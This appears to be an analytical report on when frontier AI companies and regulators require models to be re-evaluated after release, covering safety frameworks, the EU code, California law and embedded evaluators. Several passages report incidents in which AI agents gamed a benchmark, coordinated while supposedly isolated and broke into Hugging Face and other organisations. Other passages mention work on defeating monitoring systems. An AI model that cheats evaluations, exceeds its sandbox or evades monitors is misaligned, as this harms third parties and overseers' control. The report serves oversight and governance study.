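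A dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex shows how much such a rule can leave to interpretation. OpenAI treated the model as having High cyber capability, and safety experts claimed that the framework therefore required safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI replied that those applied only if the model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, which it said the model had not demonstrated. According to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), the models involved in a July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, reportedly operated independently for days. Since OpenAI had developed other models in the meantime, this doesn't prove that its original judgement of GPT-5.3-Codex was wrong. But that judgement relied on a negative result, and OpenAI needed a way to notice when its models began to show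 long-range autonomy.

After that incident, OpenAI announced on 18 August that it would rewrite the framework. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI had also concluded that its forthcoming Astra model might have reached the Critical threshold for cyber capability. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had paused some reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold.

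Enterprise DNA (2026), a commercial vendor, wrote that an increase in post-training computation would now trigger an additional review at OpenAI, which would no longer assume that earlier evaluations still held. This change would partly restore the growth trigger that OpenAI dropped in 2025 and apply it to post-training, which a rule about the main training run can miss. However, a vendor's summary is weak evidence of what a policy will say, and this one does not specify how large an increase would count.

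OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes the company's practice and is not a revised framework. Since the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI has required a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before it moves from internal use to release. It has also introduced safety cases. A released model has no further stage to enter, so these safety reviews won't by themselves update an old test result.

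OpenAI's handling of Astra better supports relying on judgement. In early August the company said the model might reach the Critical level. It then gathered more evidence and ran additional evaluations, and by 1 September it had concluded that Astra met the threshold. Under a quarterly schedule, OpenAI could have left the question open until November. But the doubt arose before release, when OpenAI was studying the model closely. Its staff may be less likely to raise similar doubts about a two-year-old model that few of them still work on.

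### Microsoft, Naver and Amazon

Under its 2025 framework, Microsoft runs a quick screen of models for signs of dangerous capabilities at least every six months, to find out whether fine-tuning and tools have made the models more capable. If the screen shows frontier-level abilities, Microsoft carries out a deeper assessment. This is one of the few company rules written explicitly for capability gains after training.

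The South Korean company Naver planned in its 2024 framework to assess its systems every three months, or sooner if performance had increased sixfold. Under its 2025 framework, Amazon instead re-evaluates a deployed model before any major update that could meaningfully improve the model's capabilities. A model that Amazon never updated could stay on sale indefinitely without triggering this rule.

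The dates in the table are those of the policy texts, since companies revise these rules often.

| Company and text | Time limit | Growth or capability limit | Other trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Three months | Fourfold rise in effective compute | None |
| Anthropic, 2024 | Six months of accumulated enhancements | Fourfold rise in effective compute | None |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Three to six months, for a report | Significantly more capable model, for an analysis | Significantly greater risk from an internal model |
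| Google DeepMind, 2024 | Three months of fine-tuning progress | Sixfold rise in effective compute | None |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | None fixed | Material change in capability | Alert thresholds |
| OpenAI, 2023 | None fixed | More than twofold rise in effective compute | Major algorithmic breakthrough |
| OpenAI, 2025 | None fixed | None fixed | Existing reports no longer "reasonably applicable" |
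| Microsoft, 2025 | Six months, for a screening test | Frontier-level result on the screen | None |
| Naver, 2024 | Three months | Sixfold rise in performance | None |
| Amazon, 2025 | None fixed | None fixed | Major update |

A December 2025 study by Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other safety-critical industries. The criteria were grouped under identifying, analysing, treating and governing risk. Re-testing rules were a small part of the assessment, which scored the timing of evaluations and the allowance for post-training gains among many other subjects. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%.

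Those marks cover what companies had written by 2025, before Anthropic's rewrite and the changes OpenAI announced after the Hugging Face incident. They also don't measure conduct, so a company that promises quarterly tests and runs them badly could outscore one that tests its models every week but promises nothing. The low marks do mean that few readers could tell from these documents when a company would next have to test a given model.

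### Frequent tests and thorough tests

Anthropic lengthened its re-testing interval from three months to six because its teams could not test well every three months. Whether that was the right decision depends on what rushed testing would miss.

Suppose a dangerous gain in a model's ability appears at a random moment. A thorough test every six months, with a 95% chance of detecting the gain each time, finds it after 3.3 months on average. A quick test every month, with only a 60% chance, finds it after about 1.2 months. This large advantage for monthly testing depends on each month's test being an independent chance to detect the gain. If the quick test missed a skill in March because the token budget was too small, it will probably miss the same skill in April. In the worst case, the monthly test finds 60% of gains within a month and never finds the other 40%.

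If the company does both, the average delay is about 1.6 months even in that worst case. This is the best argument for a design like Microsoft's, with a cheap screen on a fixed schedule and a deeper assessment when the screen raises concern. The company would also need to run the deeper assessment occasionally after a reassuring screen, to catch gains that the screen can't detect.

Anthropic's experience in 2024 fits this pattern fairly well. Missing elicitation techniques would have weakened its results however often it repeated the tests, so a longer interval was reasonable if the teams used the extra time to add them. But the company could also have kept a three-month deadline for a short set of automated tests and allowed six months for the full assessment. Its reason for the change is a good argument against requiring thorough tests every quarter, but it does much less to justify dropping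 quarterly tests altogether.

Outside reviewers also have to choose between a thorough evaluation and a recent one. METR's 11-week investigation gave it access to evidence that a few days of testing would not have turned up, but the models it judged were almost four months old when METR published. Evaluators embedded in a company could shorten that delay because they would not have to start from scratch each time.

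### Firm commitments and discretion

The people who first proposed these policies wanted them to constrain companies. Karnofsky, who developed the idea with METR in 2023, describes one original goal as a forcing function in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). If a company has said that it isn't safe to train a certain kind of model without certain safeguards, it has a reason to build them quickly. A testing deadline works similarly, because a team that must report by a fixed date has to get its evaluations ready.

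When Anthropic rewrote its policy in 2026, critics objected mainly that it had dropped its commitment to halt if it could not make its models safe enough. A LessWrong commenter recalled Anthropic employees describing the policy as an explicit commitment and inviting people to hold the company to it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi called flexibility the new version's fundamental design principle and said the change broke promises that many people had relied on for important decisions. In October 2026 the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin repeated the complaint about abandoned commitments. According to thezvi's paraphrase in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the changes as necessary for flexibility.

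In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, takes a position between the two. It welcomes Risk Reports as a gain in transparency but notes that they still rely largely on the company's own reporting. On balance, it considers honesty about constraints better than commitments that a company won't follow. It also worries that other developers will use Anthropic's example as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

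GovAI's argument is convincing for a promise to halt development alone while competitors carry on, because a company that did so might lose its place in the market, but it is weaker for a testing schedule. Anthropic missed its three-month deadline by three days when its policy required full evaluations, and a deadline for a smaller set of tests would have been easier to meet. The overrun also counts in favour of fixed dates, because Anthropic had to notice it, explain it and fix the ambiguity in its rule. A delay can't be measured this way if a company has to re-test only when it decides that its old reports are no longer reasonably applicable.

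Fixed testing dates fail when progress speeds up. An interval that suits capabilities doubling every seven months is far too long if they double every three, and a company that has met its deadline may see no need to test again sooner. Only judgement lets a company respond within days to an incident like the one at Hugging Face. A company can combine the two by keeping fixed dates and using judgement only to bring a test forward, never to postpone it. Naver's 2024 rule worked roughly this way, with a sixfold gain triggering an early test.

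A date requirement also has to apply to the evaluations themselves. Under Anthropic's current policy, a third party checks about once a year whether the company has kept its main procedural commitments. The reviewer can confirm that a Risk Report came out within six months of the last one and that its coverage date was no more than 30 days before publication. But the reviewer would have no breach to report if the evaluations in it were 15 months old.

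## Re-testing rules in law, codes of practice and evaluators' standards

Governments could close the gap in Anthropic's policy by setting a maximum age for the evaluations behind a release. Neither the European Union's code of practice nor California's frontier AI law sets one. Both require developers to report at certain times, and the EU code also calls for new assessments, but a developer can sometimes comply with either while relying on results nearly a year old.

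### The EU code's legal force

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, roughly the most advanced models on the European market. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice describes one way to meet those duties. Its testing rules are in the *Safety & Security Chapter*, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025.

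Signing the code is voluntary. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, explains that companies may show that they comply with the Act by other means. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed, while xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign. The code's timing rules apply only to signatories, but any other provider of such a model must still meet the Act's own duties.

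The Commission could not enforce those duties until 2 August 2026, when it gained powers to request information, get access to models and recall them. Access could matter a great deal when a result is old, because the Commission could test the model itself instead of waiting for the provider. The Act mentions only access through an API (the interface other software uses to reach a model) and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Draft rules that the Future of Life Institute (2026) reviewed in April add the model's weights, the infrastructure it runs on and every level of access that the provider's employees have.

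The code also calls for outside evaluators. In June 2026, seven weeks before enforcement began, the European Commission was still seeking experts' advice on how independent and how well qualified these evaluators should be (*Call for participants*, 2026).

### When the code calls for a new assessment

Signatories run lighter tests throughout a model's life, at trigger points that they choose and justify in their own safety frameworks. A trigger could be a date, a rise in training computation, wider user access, more computation per task or a new tool. These tests can be automated and don't have to meet the code's standards for rigorous evaluation. Depending on the results, the signatory may have to test more widely or carry out a full assessment.

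In a full assessment before release, the company identifies the risks, runs rigorous evaluations, estimates how likely and severe the harm would be, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. Also before release, it explains its reasoning in a Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees the code. It must repeat the process and update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its justification for release.

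The code gives examples of such grounds. The model's capabilities may have changed through further training, new tools or more computation per task. Customers may have built it into different products. The model or a similar one may have been involved in a serious incident or near miss. Evaluation methods may have improved, or new evidence may show that the old tests were a poor guide to the real world. The last two can apply even if the model hasn't changed, so a company can't defend an old negative result just because the weights are the same.

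The Model Report must also list the foreseeable conditions under which the company's justification would no longer hold. Suppose evaluators found that a model could not break into a corporate network with 50 million tokens per attempt. The company might write that this finding supports the release only while an attempt using 500 million tokens would cost more than a criminal group could pay. If token prices then fell far enough, the company would have to update its report and would struggle to argue that the change was irrelevant. This requirement is the code's most direct treatment of ageing evidence, but it works only if companies write specific conditions. Outsiders may not be able to check whether they have, because the code requires companies to publish only a summary of the report, and only in some cases.

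A company that deliberately changes a model must finish the new assessment before it puts the change on the market. If something else makes an update necessary, the company should update the report within "a reasonable amount of time" after learning of it. A company that never looks for better scaffolds may not learn of one for months.

The code also requires a company to include a safety margin when it decides whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must take account of later capability gains, under-elicitation and the past accuracy of similar assessments. The code gives no figure for the margin, but a company whose earlier negative results had often proved wrong would find a small one hard to justify.

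### The six-month update and its exemptions

Under Measure 7.6, a signatory must also give the AI Office an updated Model Report at least every six months for any model that is among its most capable on the market. This rule is stricter than Anthropic's schedule for Risk Reports because the update has to follow a full assessment, which includes evaluations. However, the signatory need not repeat any part of its previous assessment that is "still appropriate". If it decides in July that January's biology tests are still appropriate, it can use them again. The tests in an updated report may therefore be more than six months old.

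The company can skip the update if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances (what it has to work with, such as tools and computing power) have not changed since the last one. Whether an unchanged model's result can go out of date under this exemption depends on what "capabilities" means. If it means everything the weights could do under ideal elicitation, a frozen model's capabilities never change, and the company could skip every update as long as it sold the model with the same tools and safeguards. If it means what people can currently get out of the model, a better scaffold from an outside programmer would change the model's capabilities and end the exemption.

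The code's wording supports the second reading somewhat better. It defines elicitation as work that makes it possible to measure the capabilities people "can likely" attain, which depend on the methods available at the time. Its examples of change also include additional tools and more computation per task, neither of which alters the model's weights.

Even on that reading, the company needs a way to know that the model's capabilities haven't changed, and the exemption doesn't specify how recently it must have checked. The exemption also covers a model whose test turns out to have been faulty, since discovering the fault doesn't change the model. The company would have to update the report once it learned of the fault, but a fixed date is useful mainly because it applies regardless of what the company has learned.

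Under the exemption, the company may skip the six-monthly update only if there has been no change, even though an early update is necessary only after a material change. Read literally, the rule would make the six-monthly update compulsory after even a minor new tool that would never prompt an early one.

A company may also skip the update if it will release a more capable model within a month. The older model may stay on sale, but the six-month rule stops applying to it once it is no longer among the company's most capable models. A company that released a much stronger model every five months might therefore never have to write a six-monthly update.

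### "Similarly safe or safer" models

A model is also exempt from six-monthly updates if it counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model for every risk the company has identified. The reference model must normally have been through a full assessment that found its risks acceptable, and the AI Office must have its Model Report. The company also needs to know the reference model well and have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

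To make the comparison, the company checks that the new model creates no materially different way of causing harm, then runs quick, up-to-date benchmarks of general ability and of the dangerous capability. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on any of them, except for a negligible margin of error or a minor increase that adds no material risk. The company must also know of no other difference that could materially increase the risk, and must allow a wide enough margin for measurement error.

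This is a sensible way to avoid testing a weak model as thoroughly as a strong one. But the status also means the company no longer has to arrange outside evaluations of the model, give independent evaluators free access to it after release, or publish a summary of its report. If the reference model's result is wrong, the company has fewer ways to find out that the newer model is dangerous too.

Suppose a company assesses model A in January and releases model B in June as similarly safe. In November somebody finds a way to get A past the capability threshold, and A loses its status as a reference model. The company then has six months to find another reference model or do everything it had skipped for B, so B could stay on sale until the following May with its status unresolved. If the discovery also gave the company reasonable grounds to doubt B's own justification, it would have to update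 B's report within a reasonable time. The code doesn't specify how the two deadlines interact, but six months would be hard to call reasonable if the method probably works on both models.

A model already on the market when the code came out in July 2025 can be a reference model without ever having had the full assessment. This matters little for new frontier models, which would almost certainly outscore the reference model and fail the comparison. It could matter for small, cheap models that have only now caught up with the leading models of early 2025, because the evidence about these small models could rest on tests that predate the code and that no company has repeated with current methods.

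### State laws in the US

California ties a developer's main reporting duty to model releases. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and its stricter duties apply to large frontier developers, those with annual revenues above $500 million, according to the law firm ZwillGen. Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a large developer must publish a report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The report summarises the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card can serve as the report.

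The law requires a new report on these occasions but sets no maximum age for the assessments in it. It also leaves each large developer to explain in its own safety framework how it decides that a model has been substantially modified. A developer whose framework counted only further training as substantial modification could argue that giving a model new tools did not require another report.

Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they propose to the office in writing. The schedule doesn't by itself oblige them to make a new assessment each time.

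SB 53 may affect re-testing most through its more general requirement that large developers comply with the frameworks they publish. If a framework promises a new evaluation every six months, that promise becomes a legal obligation. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written as if by an imaginary developer, draws mainly on the EU code but also on SB 53, and includes a part on updating model reports. A developer that put the EU's six-month rule in a similar part of its own framework could break Californian law by missing a deadline from a voluntary European code. This gives a developer's lawyers a reason to keep dates out of the framework, although the developer can later remove a date if it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days.

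The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer might well break the law if it assured customers in December that its model could not help with a biological attack, knowing that a new technique had overturned its January test results. It is less clear whether the developer could leave the January report online. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances.

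New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like California's law, it relies mainly on published safety frameworks and reports to the state rather than on repeated tests at fixed intervals.

Illinois' SB 315 requires annual independent audits from 2028. California considered annual audits in SB 1047 but did not include them in its later bill, SB 53. An audit doesn't itself re-test the model, and auditors who check only whether a developer followed its own framework would have to accept a two-year-old evaluation if the framework allowed it. They could challenge old evidence if they also had to judge whether it still supported the developer's claims on the day of the audit.

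### Twenty business days of testing

Appendix 3.4 of the EU code also gives at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate length for an evaluation, for most risks and methods, though this is not a strict minimum. The period includes time to design or adapt tests, debug them, run them and analyse the results, and it applies to outside evaluators as well as the company's own.

AEF-1, a 2025 standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, contains almost the same figure. miclchen quotes its statement that at least 20 business days "are often necessary" for substantially novel systems. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes AEF-1 as a set of minimum operating conditions, including that evaluators have enough technical access to assess what they are testing.

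SecureBio, which helped to develop the AEF-1 standard, applies it by testing versions as close as possible to the one the developer will release. It also requests a version without safety filters, discloses how long it had access, and says in its public report if that access was insufficient. Readers can then tell how old a result is and which version it describes. SecureBio goes beyond AEF-1 by publishing corrections if it finds an error or changes its opinion. None of these practices sets a date for testing the model again.

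A minimum testing time is hard to combine with testing the final version. Suppose a company finishes training on Monday 1 March 2027 and plans to release the model two weeks later, on 15 March. Evaluators who wait for the final version have ten business days. If they want 20, they must start on 15 February, with a checkpoint from two weeks before training ends. The company could delay the release until 29 March, but it would bear the burden of the delay. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that longer evaluations take up developers' staff time and could interfere with release schedules.

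The evaluators can avoid much of the conflict by splitting the work between the two versions of the model. From 15 February they can use the unfinished model to write tasks, build scaffolding and fix bugs, and from 1 March they can run the completed tests on the final version. Ten days may be enough for those runs if everything already works, but it won't be if the last weeks of training add a skill that needs a new kind of test, or if the final checkpoint might have a bug, as happened when METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

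Charnock and colleagues suggest matching evaluators' level of access to the size of the change. For a minor update, evaluators might only need to query the model and read its answers. For a large jump in capability, they might need access to the model's internal workings and the ability to fine-tune it. A regulator could set the time for evaluation in the same way, allowing a few days for a small update and 20 or more for a model that can do something new.

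They also argue that evaluators should keep access to a model version after newer ones replace it, so that others can replicate the results. This would help with re-testing too, because evaluators need the same version they tested before to measure how much a new scaffold adds to an old model.

### A hypothetical model's year

In a hypothetical case, a large developer that has signed the EU code sells the same model in Europe and California. Its evaluators test the model from 4 to 29 January 2027 and find it below the thresholds for biological and cyber capability. The company releases the model on 15 March, gives it tools for running code and controlling other computers on 14 June, and is still selling it on 15 December. It remains the company's most capable model throughout the year.

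| Date | EU code | California |
|---|---|---|
| 15 March, release | Full assessment complete and Model Report due | Public report due, with a summary of the assessments |
| 14 June, new tools | If the change is material, new assessment and updated report due before the tools go on sale | New report due only if the model counts as substantially modified |
| 15 September | Updated report due if the June change was too small for an early update | Nothing due for the public release |
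| 14 December | Updated report due, unless the model has not changed since the last one | Nothing due for the public release |

At release, the January results are about six weeks old. Both sets of rules allow this, provided that later training has not changed the model enough to undermine the results. The code lets the company send the AI Office its full report up to 15 business days late if the Office already has an interim version and considers the company to be acting in good faith.

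The tools probably count as a material change for cyber capability, so evaluators would have to repeat the simulated network attacks with them. If the new tests take 20 business days, evaluators need to begin by 17 May. But the company might reasonably decide that January's test of laboratory knowledge was still appropriate. That result would be ten and a half months old in December, and the company would have followed the code throughout.

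If January's evaluators had already given the model tools at least as good as June's, the company could argue that the June change was not material and wait until September to update its report. It might then reuse all the January results. California might require no new report that year, although the quarterly summaries on internal use would continue.

Suppose an outside programmer publishes a scaffold in October that doubles the model's success rate on network attacks. Under the EU code, the company must reassess the model within a reasonable time of learning about the scaffold if its justification no longer holds. If the company doesn't notice the scaffold, it will probably also conclude that the model hasn't changed since June and skip the December update. California's law has no equivalent trigger for a model already on sale, so the company would have to retest only if its own framework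 required it.

### Objections to fixed reporting dates

When Meta refused to sign the code in July 2025, its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said that it created legal uncertainties and went far beyond the AI Act. Anthropic gave a more specific reason for dropping its three-month testing cycle, saying that frequent deadlines crowd out better testing. A six-monthly report could have the same effect if staff spent weeks rewriting it for a model that nobody had improved.

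But Anthropic chose six months as the replacement, so the EU's interval is not obviously too short for a large developer. The code also limits the work by letting companies cover several models in one report and reuse results that are still appropriate. Small and medium-sized companies may include less detail.

Outside evaluation could be a greater burden than the report itself. Under the code, a full assessment should generally include it, even if the assessment leads to a six-monthly update. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, is more flexible, describing outside assessments as useful "in appropriate contexts". The code does allow a company to proceed without outside evaluators if it has searched early and found nobody qualified, but the company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

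The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would be subject to it. But the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual calculations) poses systemic risk, and the experts cite estimates that hundreds of models will pass that mark within a few years. Six-monthly reports on models far behind the frontier would be expensive and add little information. The experts urged the Commission to narrow the definition, which would reduce the burden without allowing longer gaps between reports on the most dangerous models.

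Even 15 companies with one leading model each would send the AI Office about 30 updates a year if none used an exemption. For each update, somebody has to check whether the reused tests are still appropriate. The experts wanted the Office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people, and warned that nobody there was assigned to follow frontier developments and work out what they meant for the Office.

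## Continuous assessment after release

A developer can meet every deadline in these laws and policies and still miss a scaffold published between two deadlines. Several proposals would have developers keep checking whether each reassuring claim about a model still holds, and decide in advance what to do if it no longer does.

### Dynamic safety cases

Safety cases come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers build to a fixed specification and can usually leave the safety case unchanged until the design changes. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain that this works badly for AI because developers discover much of what a model can do only after training it, and then keep changing it. A company that builds a product on somebody else's model may not even know when the model has changed.

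One remedy, which Lee and colleagues credit to Cârlan and colleagues, is a dynamic safety case. The developer ties each claim in the safety case to measurements it keeps taking, and uses a partly automated system to help revise the case as the model and the evidence change.

Safety engineers call these measurements safety performance indicators, a term they also use for driverless vehicles. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) explains that each indicator has a threshold and belongs to a particular claim. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim has failed, but a claim can also fail while all its indicators are within their thresholds. Lagging indicators count past events, such as crashes, while leading indicators pick up earlier signs of trouble, such as a fail-safe that activates unexpectedly. UL 4600,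 the safety standard for autonomous products, does not let manufacturers rely on lagging indicators alone.

### A cyber claim from test to restriction

Suppose a developer claims that customers cannot use its model to break into a corporate network for less than $1,000 per successful attack. Its evidence is a test from January, in which the model failed all 40 attempts at a simulated 30-step attack and completed 12 steps on average. The true success rate could still be as high as 7% (at 95% confidence).

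The developer therefore sets up a monthly run of 20 attempts, using the best public scaffold it can find. The claim goes to review if the model completes an attack or averages more than 18 steps, or if investigators confirm a real break-in that used the model. A named manager then has five business days to investigate, and the developer gives nobody new access in the meantime. If she misses the deadline, the developer switches off long unattended sessions until she reports.

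In June an outside programmer publishes a better scaffold. In the next monthly run the model averages 19 steps but never finishes. The manager orders 60 more attempts with five times as many tokens, and fifteen succeed. Each attempt costs $200, so a successful attack costs $800 on average and the claim is false.

The developer could withdraw the model or add safeguards, but it decides to offer long sessions only to customers whose identity it has checked. It now claims that customers limited to one-hour sessions cannot carry out the attack for less than $1,000. The January test does not support this claim because the scaffold has changed. The developer has to run a new test with the one-hour limit before relying on the claim.

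Counting steps gave the developer an earlier warning than counting complete attacks would have. If the model's true success rate had been 5%, 20 attempts would have produced no successes about a third of the time.

Lee and colleagues also outline a safety case for updates. The developer shows that it followed its procedure for changes, that the new version has no statistically significant decline on safety benchmarks, and that the indicators have stayed within limits it declared beforehand. The benchmark condition is too easy to meet with a small test, such as AISI's ten attempts with each checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview. Lee and colleagues describe a better rule elsewhere in the same paper, which requires the developer to show, with a stated level of confidence, that any difference is smaller than a margin it chose in advance.

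### Sources of later evidence

Automated test results are the easiest evidence to collect repeatedly, and they are comparable from month to month if the tasks stay the same. The Frontier Model Forum cautions that automated tests often give an incomplete picture of a model's capabilities, so they work best as a screen before a deeper assessment.

A developer that monitors use can learn what customers try to do and which new techniques they have found, but it sees only what passes through its own systems. A customer who asks ten harmless-looking questions from ten accounts may leave no recognisable pattern, and the developer can't tell from its logs whether the advice worked in a laboratory. Monitoring systems also need testing. METR reported in October 2026 that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's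 system for detecting misbehaviour by its internal agents. They found several new vulnerabilities.

An incident report can be the strongest evidence that a capability exists, because it documents real harm and does not rely on a proxy task that may not resemble it. But it arrives only after the harm, and investigators still have to establish what the model contributed, including whether a search engine would have been enough for the attackers.

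Outside researchers are the most likely to find new elicitation methods because there are so many of them. Their successes are informative even if they had only ordinary access, but their failures are much less informative because a refusal may have stopped them before they reached the limit of the model's ability. These researchers may also publish a method before the developer has had time to respond.

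A bug bounty, a reward for reporting a flaw privately, reduces that last problem. Bounties are better suited to testing safeguards than to measuring capability. To measure a model's full capability through a bounty, a developer would have to give strangers a version that never refuses, and developers are especially reluctant to share that version.

### Months without an incident

A year of sales without a known attack is usually weak evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability, because several things have to happen before a capability produces a known incident.

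Suppose that, if the model has the capability, there is a 20% chance that somebody tries to use it within six months, a 50% chance that the attempt succeeds, and a 50% chance that investigators notice and trace it to the model. The chance of a known incident in that time is then only 5%. A developer that initially estimated a 10% chance that the model had the capability should lower that estimate to about 9.5% after six months without a known incident, and to 8.3% after two years. A new test with an 80% chance of finding the capability would lower the estimate from 10% to 2.2% if it found nothing.

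These probabilities are invented. The absence of reported harm is more informative about common crimes. If thousands of people try to use a model for a certain kind of fraud every day, and victims usually complain, a quiet month is good evidence that the model doesn't help much. A quiet month is much weaker evidence about biological attacks, because few people attempt them and preparations can take many months.

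A lack of reported incidents may mean that safeguards are working, in which case it is no reason to remove them. Public reports can also lag behind events. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026 that its models had broken into three outside organisations during faulty evaluations dating back to April. Anyone who checked public reports in June would have found nothing about the break-ins.

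### The Hugging Face breach and the Astra reassessment

The break-in at Hugging Face earlier that July also began with an evaluation. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, OpenAI's agents broke into the company while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. METR investigated in August and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, exchanging messages although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the scorer worked.

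A test of one agent working alone could not have shown that hundreds of agents would cooperate against a real company. The breach was also evidence about long-range autonomy. OpenAI had said that an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex, had not demonstrated this ability. The breach is weaker evidence of how often agents would do this in ordinary use, because it happened during a test of hacking ability.

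OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, added safety reviews, and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. It may also have had incidents other than the breach to learn from. California has sued OpenAI, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports the state attorney general's claim that the breach was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". If this allegation is right, OpenAI had far more evidence about its agents than the public did.

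The reassessment of GPT-6 Astra began without any known attack. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level for cyber capability. It confirmed that level on 1 September, but Reuters reported in August that it had already paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. After the designation, OpenAI released the model but, according to Axios, planned to limit the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers.

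In a dynamic safety case, the claim that Astra was below the Critical level would have failed on 7 August, when OpenAI could no longer support it. A company that waited for proof would have left the weaker controls in place for 25 more days.

In both cases OpenAI could restrict work inside the company without taking a product away from paying customers. Acting on the same doubt about a model already on sale would cost more, so a company has a greater need to decide in advance how it will respond.

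### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic committed to bringing in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access close to an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators could follow a model through training and release and investigate a new finding without first negotiating access.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive this access. The stated aim is to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware and office space and can use roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot see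 customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture.

Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions. METR may question these redactions in public as long as it does not reveal what they cover. These terms followed a dispute; earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over what evaluators published because they feared leaks of trade secrets.

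OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table shows what each evaluator at the two companies is doing.

| Company | Evaluator | Work | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Assessing risks, incidents and practices | Employee-like access; publishes without approval |
| Anthropic | SecureBio | Reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of the August Risk Report | Narrow scope; needs approval to publish |
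| Anthropic | Accenture, through its AI business Faculty | Model evaluations and adversarial testing | Early stage; Anthropic pays for the work |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their alignment or controls | Six people for four months; may explain the limits of its work |
| OpenAI | METR | Alignment and monitoring in the largest reinforcement learning run | Access depends on the task |
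| OpenAI | Goodfire | Analysing models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |
| OpenAI | Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's alignment evaluations | Access depends on the task |

The work at OpenAI mostly concerns propensity and monitoring. For example, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes plans to examine whether training gives models an incentive to subvert oversight and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such subversion. None of the four assignments, as ITPro describes them, is to test whether new methods elicit more capability from a model already released. An old negative result could therefore remain unexamined even with evaluators on site.

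Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs as thezvi, praises OpenAI's choice of partners in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but argues that the pilot falls short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. OpenAI gives assessors some of the resources its own researchers use, including checkpoints, source code and training data, but only as each evaluation requires. Assessors can use this access to answer a question they and OpenAI agreed on beforehand, but they are less likely to discover a problem that only OpenAI's staff know about.

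METR has since published two reviews of Anthropic's August Risk Report, on 20 October and 5 November, while OpenAI's evaluators have only just begun. Both companies take part voluntarily and choose their own evaluators. Accenture's independence is a particular concern because it already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. Tom's Guide cites an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

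### Audit conclusions that lapse

An auditor could also state when a conclusion expires. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that an audit's assurance remain valid only while its assumptions hold. Auditors would either set an end date or maintain a "live certification". After a material change, they would flag or downgrade the live certification until they had reviewed the change. Each certificate would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers access the model.

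Those examples are all things the company controls, so a certificate with only those conditions would stay valid even after an outsider published a better scaffold. For a finding about dangerous capability, auditors would need to add conditions about elicitation, for instance that no public method raises the model's score on a named test above a set level. If a model learned during deployment, a condition tying the certificate to a named version would stop being met almost at once.

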